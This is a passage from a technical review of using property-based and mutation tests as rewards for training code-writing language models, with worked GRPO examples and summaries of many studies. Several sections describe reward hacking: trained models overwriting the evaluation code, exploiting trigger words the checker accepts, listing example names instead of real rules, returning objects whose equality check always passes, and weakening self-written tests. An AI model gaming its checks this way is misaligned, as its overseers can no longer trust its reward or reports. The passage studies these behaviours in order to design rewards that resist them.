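A fault that shows up in one test in 50 has a difficulty of 0.98. The hardest programs are the most useful for a screen, because nearly any test catches the easy ones. The sample should be refreshed during training because the model's mistakes will change as it improves.

*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on mutants alone. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write ordinary unit tests, rewarding each test for killing mutants that earlier tests had missed. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, the share of mutants killed rose from 45.5% to 74.0%. They then used the tests to choose among ten programs that Llama 3 8B had written for each problem. The share of problems solved rose only from 45.7% to 48.8%, though choosing a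 correct program whenever there was one would have solved 70.1%.

### Equivalent mutants and overly strict properties

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no sound test can kill them. For example, a mutant of an integer sort may change which of two equal integers comes first, which leaves the output the same. No general procedure can identify all of these equivalent mutants.

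*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats equivalent mutants as a negligible share of all mutants, but they can be a large share of those that survive. If 5 of 100 mutants are equivalent and a good test kills 90, half of the 10 survivors are equivalent. *MutDafny* (2025) analysed 284 surviving mutants, of which 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 revealed weak specifications and 50 were unclear.

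Comparing outputs avoids most of the manual work of identifying equivalent mutants. Silva and colleagues run the original program and each surviving mutant on the same Hypothesis inputs, and inspect only the mutants whose output differs on at least one input. These inputs should come from a broader generator than the test's own. If neither generator produces duplicates, a sort that drops them looks equivalent to a correct one, and the comparison discards the mutant that would have shown that the test never tries duplicates. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, avoids equivalent mutants by using hand-picked mutants that are known to violate a property.

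A test that checks nothing can also have a mutation score above zero. For a function that swaps the case of a letter, *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports a score of 0.94 for an exact specification, 0.36 for a weak one, and 0.09 for an empty one that accepts everything. A tester can find this baseline for a property-based test by removing the assertions and counting the mutants that still fail, usually because they crash.

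Each property added to catch wrong programs that still pass is another chance to include a false one. If a task has several right answers and the screen for wrong programs treats every difference from the reference solution as a fault, some of the programs labelled wrong are correct, and a model asked to write a property that rejects them will write an unsound one. Each program that still passes therefore needs checking against the specification before a model writes a property to reject it, and each new property has to pass on the correct solutions before it is added.

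Redundant properties carry this risk for no benefit. The reward that Zhu and colleagues used suggests starting with the property that rejects the most wrong programs and adding another only if it rejects one that those already chosen miss. If the program that returns its input unchanged is added to the sorting table, this rule keeps the element and ordering checks and drops the length check.

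## How false and weak properties distort the reward

Some false and weak properties will get through any screen. A single GRPO group illustrates their effect on training. Suppose the task is to list a number's prime factors in ascending order, each as many times as it divides the number, and the test input is 12. The model writes eight programs. Three correctly return [2, 2, 3], three drop repeated factors and return [2, 3], and two return the factors out of order, as [3, 2, 2].

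These three properties describe the task completely:

```python
assert fs == sorted(fs)                  # ascending
assert all(is_prime(f) for f in fs)      # all prime
assert prod(fs) == n                     # product equals n
```

Suppose the model that writes the tests also adds a property requiring the factors to be distinct, perhaps because it treated factorising a number as listing its prime divisors. That property is false for 12 and every other number with a repeated prime factor. The table shows the advantage each program would receive with different sets of properties.

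| Properties checked | Reward | [2, 2, 3] (correct) | [2, 3] | [3, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ascending, prime, product | either | +1.29 | -0.77 | -0.77 |
| ascending, prime, product, distinct | all-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ascending, prime, product, distinct | share passed | +0.58 | +0.58 | -1.73 |
| ascending, prime, distinct | all-or-nothing | -0.77 | +1.29 | -0.77 |
| ascending, prime, distinct | share passed | -0.16 | +1.12 | -1.44 |
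| ascending, prime | either | +0.58 | +0.58 | -1.73 |

With the false property added, no list can satisfy all four properties for 12. The all-or-nothing reward is therefore 0 for every program, and the model learns nothing from the task. The share reward is worse because it gives correct programs and programs that return [2, 3] the same score, 3/4. The correct programs fail the false property because they repeat a factor, and the others fail the product check. Training then reinforces both equally, just as it would if the tester had left out the product check (the last row).

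If the false property replaces the product check, only programs that return [2, 3] receive the all-or-nothing reward, so training makes correct programs less likely. The share reward penalizes correct programs less but still gives incorrect ones a higher reward.

When the properties contradict each other, no program can pass them all, so an all-or-nothing reward wastes the task. Many invented rules don't contradict anything, and these do more harm. For example, one rule in Haeri and Ghelichi's study says a Roman-numeral parser must reject "IIII", and a program can easily obey it along with all the sound properties. An all-or-nothing reward would then go only to programs that follow the unrequested rule, and the training curve would look like ordinary progress.

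A contradiction is easier to notice, since every program scores 0 and one property accounts for many of the failures, but some training methods hide it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe one such method, DAPO, which discards any group of programs that all receive the same reward. This saves computation, but a task with contradictory properties then drops out of training unnoticed unless someone keeps a list of discarded tasks.

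### How errors add up

If each property is sound with probability $s$, independently of the others, all $K$ properties for a task are sound with probability $s^K$. Human raters judged 79% of the properties in valid tests from GPT-4 and its contemporaries to be sound. At that rate, about 31% of tasks with five properties would have all five sound ($0.79^5 \approx 0.31$).

| Share of properties that are sound | 3 properties | 5 properties | 10 properties |
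|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 49% | 31% | 9% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Errors in the properties for a single task are probably not independent, because one ambiguous sentence can mislead a model about several properties at once, and some tasks are harder to describe than others. If 21% of properties are false and they all fall in the same 21% of tasks, the other 79% of tasks have a fully sound set. With five properties per task, the true share of tasks with a fully sound set is probably between 31%, the figure for independent errors, and 79%.

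Haeri and Ghelichi's results show this kind of clustering. The rule about "IIII" turned up in two separate sets of tests. In another experiment, a model wrote example tests from a short description of a function that turns a positive integer into a spreadsheet column name. In all three independent attempts, it tested the input 0 and assumed the function should raise an error. The specification doesn't define a result for 0, and the reference implementation returns an empty string.

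When false properties cluster in fewer tasks, more tasks escape damage, but the damaged ones are harder to repair. The same model may produce the same false property when asked again, and a majority vote among its answers would then keep it. Giving the model more information about the task helps more than asking it again. On three tasks with tricky rules, tests written from short descriptions rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the full list of rules never did.

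The list of rules has to be correct. Haeri and Ghelichi added to each specification a false rule that made the bug in the code count as correct behavior, and 15 of the 87 resulting tests conflicted with the reference. The faulty programs still failed, because other tests covered the true rules. If the reward had required passing every test, correct programs would have failed too.

### How often properties and example tests disagree

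In an early study, *From Prompts to Properties*, Bose (2025) tried to measure how much properties add to example tests. Two older open models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, extracted properties from 200 short Python problems and then wrote programs to satisfy them. Bose sorted the properties by hand and reports 70% to 76% as valid, 14% to 18% as redundant and 9% to 13% as missing. The scheme also had a category for incorrect properties, but the three reported shares already add up to 100%, so the study gives no rate for them.

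Between 43% and 52% of the programs passed all their property checks. Bose concludes that example tests overestimate correctness, partly because StarCoder scored 52% on properties and 58.8% on example tests on one benchmark. However, 58.8% is the chance that at least one of ten programs passes the example tests. For a single program, the chance was 49.1%. By this single-program measure, CodeLlama did worse on properties than on example tests, but StarCoder did slightly better, so the comparison is weak evidence that example tests overestimate correctness.

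A better comparison counts how many programs that pass their example tests then fail a property. Holloway, Wang and colleagues made this comparison in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, using a method they call X-PBT. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs for problems from HumanEval and MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. Depending on the setting, 2.8% to 15.3% of the programs that passed the example tests failed a property-based test written by a model. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed a larger, held-out set of tests still failed a property-based test.

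Each of these failures either prevented a false acceptance, because the program was wrong, or was a false rejection, because the property was wrong. Even if false properties caused all of them, the tests would have wrongly rejected no more than 7.4% of the programs that passed everything else. That is much lower than the 31% calculation would suggest, probably because the tasks are short and the models that write the tests have improved. But 7.4% is an average, and the failures could be concentrated in a few tasks on which every correct program fails.

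Holloway and colleagues also had the models test each other's programs, and found that the failure rates did not come from models judging their own work. Their manual audit found that 26% of the property failures exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. A program with the same bug as the reference passes any example test whose expected output came from that reference, but a property written from the specification can catch the bug. So when a property fails on the reference solution, someone should look at the failing input before deleting the property.

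### Random errors

Theory about noisy rewards usually starts with random errors, where the reward is wrong with some fixed probability, whatever the program looks like. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO under this assumption. The quantity that matters in their analysis is

$$J = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) - \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})$$

which equals 1 minus the false-rejection rate minus the false-acceptance rate. If $q$ is the share of all programs that pass, the average advantage of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones by

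$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

When $J$ is positive, training makes correct programs more common. When it is zero, there is no systematic change, and when it is negative, wrong programs come to dominate. In the factorisation example, $J$ is 1 with the three sound properties. Adding the false property under the all-or-nothing reward lowers it to 0, because no program passes. Replacing the product check lowers it to -0.6, because no correct program passes and three of the five wrong ones do.

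False rejections and false acceptances lower $J$ equally, but they change $q$ differently, so they do their damage at different stages. This table applies the formula to a problem that the model rarely solves and one that it nearly always solves:

| Share of programs that are correct | No errors | 30% false rejections | 30% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

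When a problem is hard, false acceptances give many wrong programs the same reward as the few correct ones. False rejections do more harm on easy problems. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, and the results fit this pattern. Without these errors, the model solved 20.8% of problems. With $J$ at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

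Their theory also predicts that random errors slow training without changing where it ends, as long as $J$ is positive. With $J$ at 0.5, for example, training should take about twice as many steps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation makes up for errors, using two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems. It found that the gap in accuracy persisted even with many more sampled answers per problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that the prediction assumes training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, training settles at a level that depends on $J$.

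Models differ a lot in how many errors they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 76% it reached without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. How the errors are distributed also matters. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues with unit-test rewards, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3 to 4.7 points. A false property also affects a whole group, but does so every time the task comes up.

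That persistence is the main objection to applying these results to real tests. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random reversals are a poor model of checkers that follow fixed rules and so make the same mistake every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, that study used the model's own wrong answers as the expected answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used similar wrong answers and found little loss in most settings at error rates up to 30%. Llama got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems, but Qwen tolerated up to 70% on maths and science.

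Both studies found that a small share of wrong answers does little harm, at least in maths. The same may not hold for false properties, because a single false rule that a model often invents can distort the reward in the same direction across many similar tasks.

Corrections for random errors don't solve the problem of false properties. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often rewards are reversed and adjusts the training signal to compensate. But if a false property gives every program for a task a 0, the rewards are all equal and the correction can't separate right programs from wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed on wrong answers drawn from the model's own errors, even when it used the true error rates.

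### What optimisation adds

Training keeps running new programs against the same test suite. Programs that pass become more common, so a gap in the tests that matters little at first can matter more later.

In the last row of the factorisation table, the product check is missing. All the correct programs pass and so do three of the five wrong ones, which makes $J$ 0.4. Training removes only the wrong programs that return factors out of order, although by the theory for random errors it should eventually remove all the wrong ones. Every remaining program then gets full marks, so $J$ is 0, and half of them still return [2, 3].

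The distortion can get worse if a wrong program starts out more common than the correct one. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, the accepted answer with the highest initial probability gradually displaces the other accepted answers, even though all receive the same reward. They derive this for several correct answers, but the same mathematics applies to a wrong answer that the checks always accept.

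Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately put gaps of this kind in checkers for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger word and how much using it raised the reward. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

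The last result is a reason to use many random inputs. A program that drops repeated factors fails on 12 and passes on 15. If most lists of inputs contain a number with a repeated factor, the program will seldom earn the reward.

Like a weak property, a checker used by Helff and colleagues accepted answers that did not solve the task. The tasks asked a model to infer a logical rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer gave the right labels. The trained models learned to list the labels instead of stating a rule, one of them on up to 74% of hard tasks. From about step 250 of training, a gap opened between the reward and the true quality of the answers. A stricter checker that rejected such lists prevented this gap.

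Gaps in the tests do not always lead to this. C. Zhang's 2026 experiment, also in Gupta and Joshi's review, used the original MBPP tests, which accepted 15.3% of the programs that more thorough tests rejected. Inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps.

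One likely reason is that the gaps in those tests differed from task to task, so no single exploit worked on all of them. If so, a flaw in the code that runs every test is more dangerous than a weak property in one task. For instance, if the test runner counts any `ValueError` as a pass, the model can pass the tests in every task by raising one. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, the model could overwrite the code that evaluated its programs. In the end, 99.9% of its answers exploited this, and it solved only 1.2% of the problems.

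If a checker rejects some correct answers, the model may also learn to give only the kinds of correct answers it accepts. One of Egashira's checkers rejected correct answers in English, and the model started answering in Chinese. If a property forbids "IIII", the model would learn to write parsers that reject "IIII", and it might be just as strict in other tasks.

### Choosing the reward

Each property added to a reward catches some wrong programs and risks rejecting correct ones. Let $a$ be the share of wrong programs that the current checks accept, $c$ the share of those that the new property catches, and $f$ the share of correct programs that it rejects. If the current checks accept nearly all correct programs, the new property raises $J$ when

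$$f < a \times c$$

Suppose the example tests accept 8% of wrong programs, roughly the figure for MBPP after correcting for programs mislabeled as wrong. A property that catches half of those accepted programs is worth adding only if it rejects fewer than 4% of correct programs. If a false property rejects every correct program, an unscreened property with a 21% chance of being false rejects 21% of correct programs on average, far above that limit. Screening that leaves only 1% of properties false lowers the average to 1%, well within the limit.

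The all-or-nothing reward is the better default for properties that pass the screen. In the factorisation group, the share reward gave wrong programs as much credit as correct ones. The share reward does prevent one false property from reducing every score to 0, but it is safer to take doubtful properties out of the reward and record their results for review.

Sound but weak properties, such as ascending order, work well as a gate. A program that fails any of them gets a reward of 0, and one that passes them all is then scored by another method.

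Example tests are the obvious requirement to add to the properties. In the group with no product check, adding the single example `factorise(12) == [2, 2, 3]` restores the correct advantages of +1.29 and -0.77. The properties also catch programs that memorise the examples. Some programs pass even held-out example tests but still fail a property, which is another reason to use both, as long as the properties are sound.

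In code, the whole reward might look like this:

```python
def reward(program):
    outputs = run_in_sandbox(program, inputs)      # the program sees only the inputs
    record(doubtful_properties, outputs)           # for review, no effect on the score
    if not satisfies(outputs, confirmed_properties):
        return 0                                   # the gate
    return 1 if matches(outputs, examples) else 0
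```

Without trusted examples, failing a weak check is better evidence that a program is wrong than passing is that it is correct, so penalties are more reliable than rewards. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* shows this with a different kind of weak check, which scores each program by how often its output agrees with the most common output among the sampled programs. Of the programs from Qwen3-4B that scored 0.5 or less, 92% failed the hidden tests, while only 56% of those with a perfect score passed them. Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of the problems, since about 74% of all the model's programs were wrong.

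The study compared several ways of training on this score and on the public example tests:

| Training method, Qwen3-4B | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| GRPO on the agreement score | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| penalties for low scores only | 25.7% | 39.4% |
| no credit for the top half, plus a limit on randomness | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| GRPO on the public example tests | 33.8% | 35.4% |

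Ordinary GRPO on the agreement score made the programs less varied without making them much better. Penalties alone made the model's output increasingly random until training collapsed, so the limit on randomness was necessary. Weak properties could be used in the same way, penalizing programs that fail them and giving no credit to those that pass, but the gains may not carry over because agreement between programs is a different signal. Using the public examples also worked much better than training directly on agreement when the model had one attempt, which is a good reason to collect even a few trusted answers.

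The properties should be hidden from the model being trained, because a model that has them in its prompt can write code that satisfies those properties and nothing more. Hiding them helps only partly, since training still reinforces any program that passes by luck. In Egashira's experiments, occasional use of the trigger was enough for training to reinforce it.

A program can also pass a property by interfering with the check. In Python, it can return an object whose `==` comparison is always true, which would satisfy `prod(fs) == n` for any `n`. Running the program in a separate process and converting its output to plain numbers, text and lists before the check prevents this, and also stops the program from overwriting the checks.

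The model that writes the properties should be different from the one that writes the code, though this may help less than people expect. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cycle of self-deception" in which tests share the flaws of the code they check, so its Property-Generated Solver separates writing code from writing tests. But Holloway and colleagues found similar failure rates whichever model wrote the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading models used as judges, whose errors overlapped so much that they amounted to about two independent votes. Giving the property writer a complete specification probably helps more than switching models.

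If the model being trained also writes the properties, it can raise its reward by writing weaker ones. Using a separate, fixed model to write the properties, or freezing them before training, prevents this.

Some errors will only appear once training has started, so a few trusted checks should stay outside the reward. If the reward rises but the score on those checks does not, the programs are probably exploiting a gap in the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false rejections and false acceptances separately on the model's own answers, at the start and end of training. This need not take much work. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict which tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false acceptances.

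Rejected programs are also worth checking. For maths answers, Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which consults a small second model only when the main checker rejects an answer. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Similarly, when a program passes every example but fails one property, a reviewer could check that property against the specification.

When an audit finds wrong programs that pass, the property needs repairing, because penalising those particular programs can backfire. In a small simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a correct answer, a wrong answer that the checker accepts and an answer that it rejects start out equally likely. Penalising the accepted wrong answers also makes the correct ones less likely at first, because the two have similar features. The same could easily happen with programs that return [2, 3] and [2, 2, 3],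 which may differ by a single line. Restoring the product check separates the two programs directly.

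## What happened when property checks were used to repair programs and train models

The simplest way to use a failed property is to show it to the model that wrote the program and ask for a corrected version. This repair doesn't change the model's weights, so a false property can only damage the program being repaired. Training on a false property could teach the model to keep writing incorrect code, but there is much less evidence about training than about repair.

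### Repairing programs with properties

He and colleagues built Property-Generated Solver around two roles, a coder that writes the program and a tester that writes the checks. They work in a loop:

1. The tester writes up to five properties, each as a Python function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false.
2. It screens these functions. Each has to accept the public examples, and ideally it also rejects wrong outputs from earlier versions of the program.
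3. It writes a script that produces 20 more inputs.
4. The program runs on those inputs and on the public examples, with a limit of six seconds for each.
5. If a check fails, the coder gets one failing input, the program's output and a description of the violated property, and revises the program.

The loop ends when every check passes or when the budget of five rounds runs out.

For the program that drops repeated prime factors, a failed example test would show only that the answer for 12 should be [2, 2, 3]. A failed property test could show that the program returned [2] for 4, even though the factors must multiply to give the input. He et al. argue that this feedback is more useful because it includes the rule the program broke.

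The system was tested with three models from 2024 and early 2025 on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a collection of 880 contest problems. The table shows the share of problems solved with the system, with direct prompting (no feedback), and with Self-Debugging, where the model explains its own code and revises it using the public examples.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct prompting | Self-Debugging | Property-Generated Solver |
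|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | HumanEval | 76.2% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | MBPP | 56.8% | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval | 87.8% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP | 59.4% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 31.8% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | HumanEval | 93.3% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
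| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | MBPP | 63.8% | 74.4% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | LiveCodeBench | 64.4% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

On average, Property-Generated Solver scored 9.2 points higher than direct prompting and 3.2 points higher than Self-Debugging, so about two thirds of the improvement was available without any properties. The paper's headline gain of 23.1% to 37.3% over earlier methods is relative, and it is measured on problems that are hard for direct prompting. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the three leads over Self-Debugging amount to eight, three and two problems.

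To measure what the properties added, He and colleagues looked at the LiveCodeBench problems that the distilled R1 model failed at first but could solve with feedback from the hidden tests. Feedback from the public examples was enough to solve 46.6% of them. Adding the properties raised that to 75.9%.

These repairable problems are a small part of the benchmark, about 13% if the 10.1-point rise in the model's overall score corresponds to 75.9% of them. The properties would then account for about 4 points, or about 34 of the 880 problems. That gain is still worthwhile because the public examples no longer revealed any fault in those programs.

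The choice of failing input mattered as much as having the properties. The distilled R1 model solved 74.5% of LiveCodeBench when given the shortest failing input, 72.1% with one of median length, and 71.5% with the longest. Self-Debugging reached 72.5% with the same model, so the property-based method beat it only with the shortest of these three inputs. Choosing the input that ran the most lines of code also gave 72.1%. He and colleagues suggest that the model tries to trace the program without running it and makes mistakes when the trace is long.

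Property-Generated Solver only picks the shortest of the failing inputs it already has. The Hypothesis library would also shrink that input, which might help further, but the study didn't try it.

The same experiments give a good reason not to rely on public examples alone. This is how often programs from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 passed the public and hidden tests on LiveCodeBench:

| Difficulty | Passed public examples | Passed hidden tests | Correct share of programs that passed the examples |
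|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 62.4% | 95% |
| Medium | 33.2% | 17.5% | 53% |
| Hard | 18.1% | 1.1% | 6% |

The last column assumes that every program that passed the hidden tests also passed the examples. If programs were rewarded only for passing the public examples, about 94% of the rewarded programs on hard problems would be wrong. But better feedback can't make up for a weak coder. On these hard problems, Property-Generated Solver raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 1.1% to only 2.6%, while it raised the distilled R1 model from 28.1% to 40.7%.

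Some programs stayed wrong but failed more visibly. With the distilled R1 model, the share of final programs that gave a wrong answer fell from 25.3% to 10.5%, while the share that ended in a runtime error, which includes failed property checks, rose from 4.6% to 11.8%. Visible failures are better because a user can discard the program, and training can assign it a reward of 0.

He and colleagues present the properties as independent of the coder's mistakes, but their published prompt for the tester weakens this claim because it includes the candidate solution alongside the problem statement. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models catch far fewer faults when they are shown the faulty code. Screening the properties against public examples removes some false ones, but it can't restore a property that the tester left out because the code misled it. The prompt for writing inputs contains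 only the problem statement, and anyone copying the method can easily limit the prompt for properties in the same way.

### What newer models do with test feedback

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar loop with newer models and a stricter separation between testing and repair. It used ordinary regression tests instead of properties, on real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. The tester reads the issue and the unrepaired code but not the proposed fix, and gets up to five attempts to write a test that fails on the unrepaired code. A script then freezes the test so the repair model can't edit it. The repair model can revise its fix up to five times.

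Both roles ran on Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, except in one comparison where GPT-5.6-sol wrote the tests.

| Repair model | Source of the tests | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before extra training | no tests | 61.2% |
| Qwen, before extra training | Qwen, before extra training | 57.3% |
| Qwen, before extra training | GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% |
| Qwen, after training for repair | no tests | 68.3% |
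| Qwen, after training for repair | Qwen, after training for testing | 72.6% |

Tests from the untrained tester made repair worse. Only 22.2% of its attempts produced a test that failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the accepted fix. A test can fail on the unrepaired code because it asks for something the issue never mentioned, and the repair model may then break a good fix while trying to satisfy it. Training raised the tester's success rate to 62.2%, and its tests then added 4.3 points to the trained repair model's score. (Part of that gain may come from the extra computation, which Tao and colleagues did not match between the two settings.)

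This problem was less severe for Property-Generated Solver, probably because contest problems come with examples that can expose a false property. Software issues usually lack such examples. For tasks without trusted examples, using no tests is safer than using tests from a weak model.

### Training on property-based tests

A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no published run in which a language model wrote property-based tests and another model trained on the results, so the benefit of such a reward is still unmeasured. Holloway and colleagues used model-written properties to evaluate finished programs, and He and colleagues used them to repair programs, but neither group trained a model.

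The closest case to using model-written property-based tests as rewards is *Option-GRPO*, from November 2026. It trained Qwen3-32B to write code for 12 Python libraries. Before this training, the model correctly completed only 10.5% of names from these libraries, compared with 91.5% for NumPy. A program that doesn't parse gets a main reward of 0, and the reward rises in steps to 1.0 for a program that passes the property-based tests.

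A fixed procedure, not a language model, wrote those tests, so they are only a comparison for model-written properties. The procedure reads each function's type annotations and source code and produces about four tests per function. The tests check that the output has the declared type and a plausible size, that a second run gives the same result, and that the function handles edge cases such as empty inputs. The procedure also turns any assertions in the library's source code into tests.

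One test printed in *Option-GRPO* is for Daft, a library for tables of data. It filters a three-row table for values above 1, then checks only that no more than three rows are left. A filter that kept every row or removed every row would pass. The test also uses one fixed table, whereas a Hypothesis test would generate many. Annotations can supply thousands of such checks with almost no effort, but they don't specify that exactly the rows above 1 should remain. A language model could get that rule from the documentation.

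Training worked even with these weak tests. *Option-GRPO* reports results for plain GRPO and for its full method, which also teaches the model reusable sequences of library calls. One automatic procedure produced the tasks, the tests and the reward, so the study also scored programs by comparing their output with that of a reference solution, and added 132 tasks based on the libraries' tutorials and documentation.

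| Tasks | Scored by | Before training | Plain GRPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | property-based tests | 28.5% | 52.7% | 61.4% |
| Generated | reference output | not reported | 44.7% | 54.2% |
| Tutorial | property-based tests | not reported | 50.8% | 57.3% |
| Tutorial | reference output | 21.4% | 43.6% | 51.8% |

The last row is the most convincing because neither its tasks nor its scores came from the procedure behind the reward. Plain GRPO raised the model's success rate there from 21.4% to 43.6%, and the full method added another 8.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 11.6). The trained model also beat much larger models on the two libraries that were unfamiliar to all of them. It scored 56.2% and 37.8% when judged by reference output, while the better of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% and 31.8%.

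The contribution of the property-based tests is less clear. The model reached 34.2% on the generated tasks with an all-or-nothing reward and 61.4% with the full reward, but the full reward adds three things at once: partial credit for programs that fail, a bonus for tidy code, and a bonus for agreeing with other samples. No reported run kept the partial credit but dropped the property-based tests, so their value can't be isolated.

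The gap is surprisingly large, since Li, Liu and colleagues found no lasting benefit from partial credit on ordinary programming problems. One possible reason is that programs for an unfamiliar library often crash before they return anything, so credit for getting further teaches the model something useful, whereas most wrong programs for ordinary problems already run.

### How often the rewarded programs were right

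*Option-GRPO* also compared the output of 9,509 programs from both training methods with the reference output. All of these programs had passed the property-based tests and so earned the top grade. The output matched for 91.2% of them overall, 95.4% for tasks with a single library call, 88.5% for short chains of calls and 76.6% for full programs.

These figures measure only false acceptance. The check excluded correct programs that failed a test, so the study gives no estimate of false rejections, and 91.2% is not the reward's overall accuracy.

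The 91.2% is also a share of the programs that passed, and the usual false-acceptance rate is a share of the wrong programs. The table of results gives a rough lower limit for that rate. On the generated tasks, 61.4% of the full method's programs passed the property-based tests and 54.2% matched the reference. At least 7.2% of all programs must then have passed without matching. Since 45.8% of the programs didn't match, the tests accepted at least 16% of those:

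$$\frac{61.4 - 54.2}{100 - 54.2} \approx 0.16$$

For plain GRPO the same calculation gives 14%. The true rates are higher if the tests also rejected some programs that matched. However, a few outputs that differ from the reference may be correct.

Much of the agreement probably comes from the type check rather than the properties. Of the programs that ran and returned the right type, 18.2% from plain GRPO and 8.1% from the full method gave the wrong output, which is roughly 13% overall. Of the programs that passed the property-based tests, 8.8% gave the wrong output. If the two checks covered similar programs, the properties caught only about a third of the wrong programs that returned the right type, which leaves plenty of room for stronger properties to catch more.

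### Other checks that cover many inputs

A reward can also use a proof instead of random tests. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), each task includes a specification in Dafny, and Qwen2.5-7B has to write the missing code. The model gets 1.0 if Dafny proves that the code meets the specification, 0.1 if the code builds without being proved to meet it, and 0 otherwise. Both positive rewards require the code to pass checks against cheating.

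A proof covers every valid input, including any that a test generator would miss. But the reward still depends on the specification. A program that always returns 0 would receive the full reward under the weak ladder specification that Silva and colleagues found.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on hand-written checks for particular errors. Like a sound property, such a check can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. The paper warns that a language model's judgments lack this guarantee because the model may reject valid solutions. Unscreened model-written properties carry the same risk, even though they look like hand-written checks.

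### A renaming check that stopped shortcuts

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that adding one property to a reward can change what a model learns. In the paper's tasks, a model reads descriptions of trains, some labelled "eastbound", and has to find the rule behind the labels. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. Models sometimes cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name.

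The usual checker only compares labels, so a list of names passes. The stricter checker first renames all the trains and cars, so that `train0` might become `t1`, but leaves colours and other attributes alone. The rule about red cars still works after renaming and the list of names doesn't. If $V(h, T)$ is 1 when answer $h$ gives the right labels on task $T$, and $\varphi$ is the renaming, an answer is a shortcut when

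$$V(h, T) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad V(h, \varphi(T)) = 0$$

This is a metamorphic relation, because changing the names shouldn't change which trains are eastbound.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker used for the reward. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both checkers on a scale up to 10. In the run rewarded by the usual checker, the two scores began to diverge around step 250 and were about 3.5 points apart by the end. In the run rewarded by the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

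The renaming check also catches shortcuts that a reader might miss. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, which looks like a proper rule, but it identified the cars by name. GPT-5 used shortcuts on only 4 of 1,000 tasks, while GPT-5 mini used them on more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting and on none at its lowest. These models are from 2025, and Helff and colleagues give no results for newer ones.

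The result should partly carry over to code. The answers in these tasks are small logic programs, and the cheating ones memorise their examples. Fresh random inputs already prevent memorisation when the properties are strong. Renaming is more useful when a task has no strong properties but has a few trusted examples that the model can see in its prompt.

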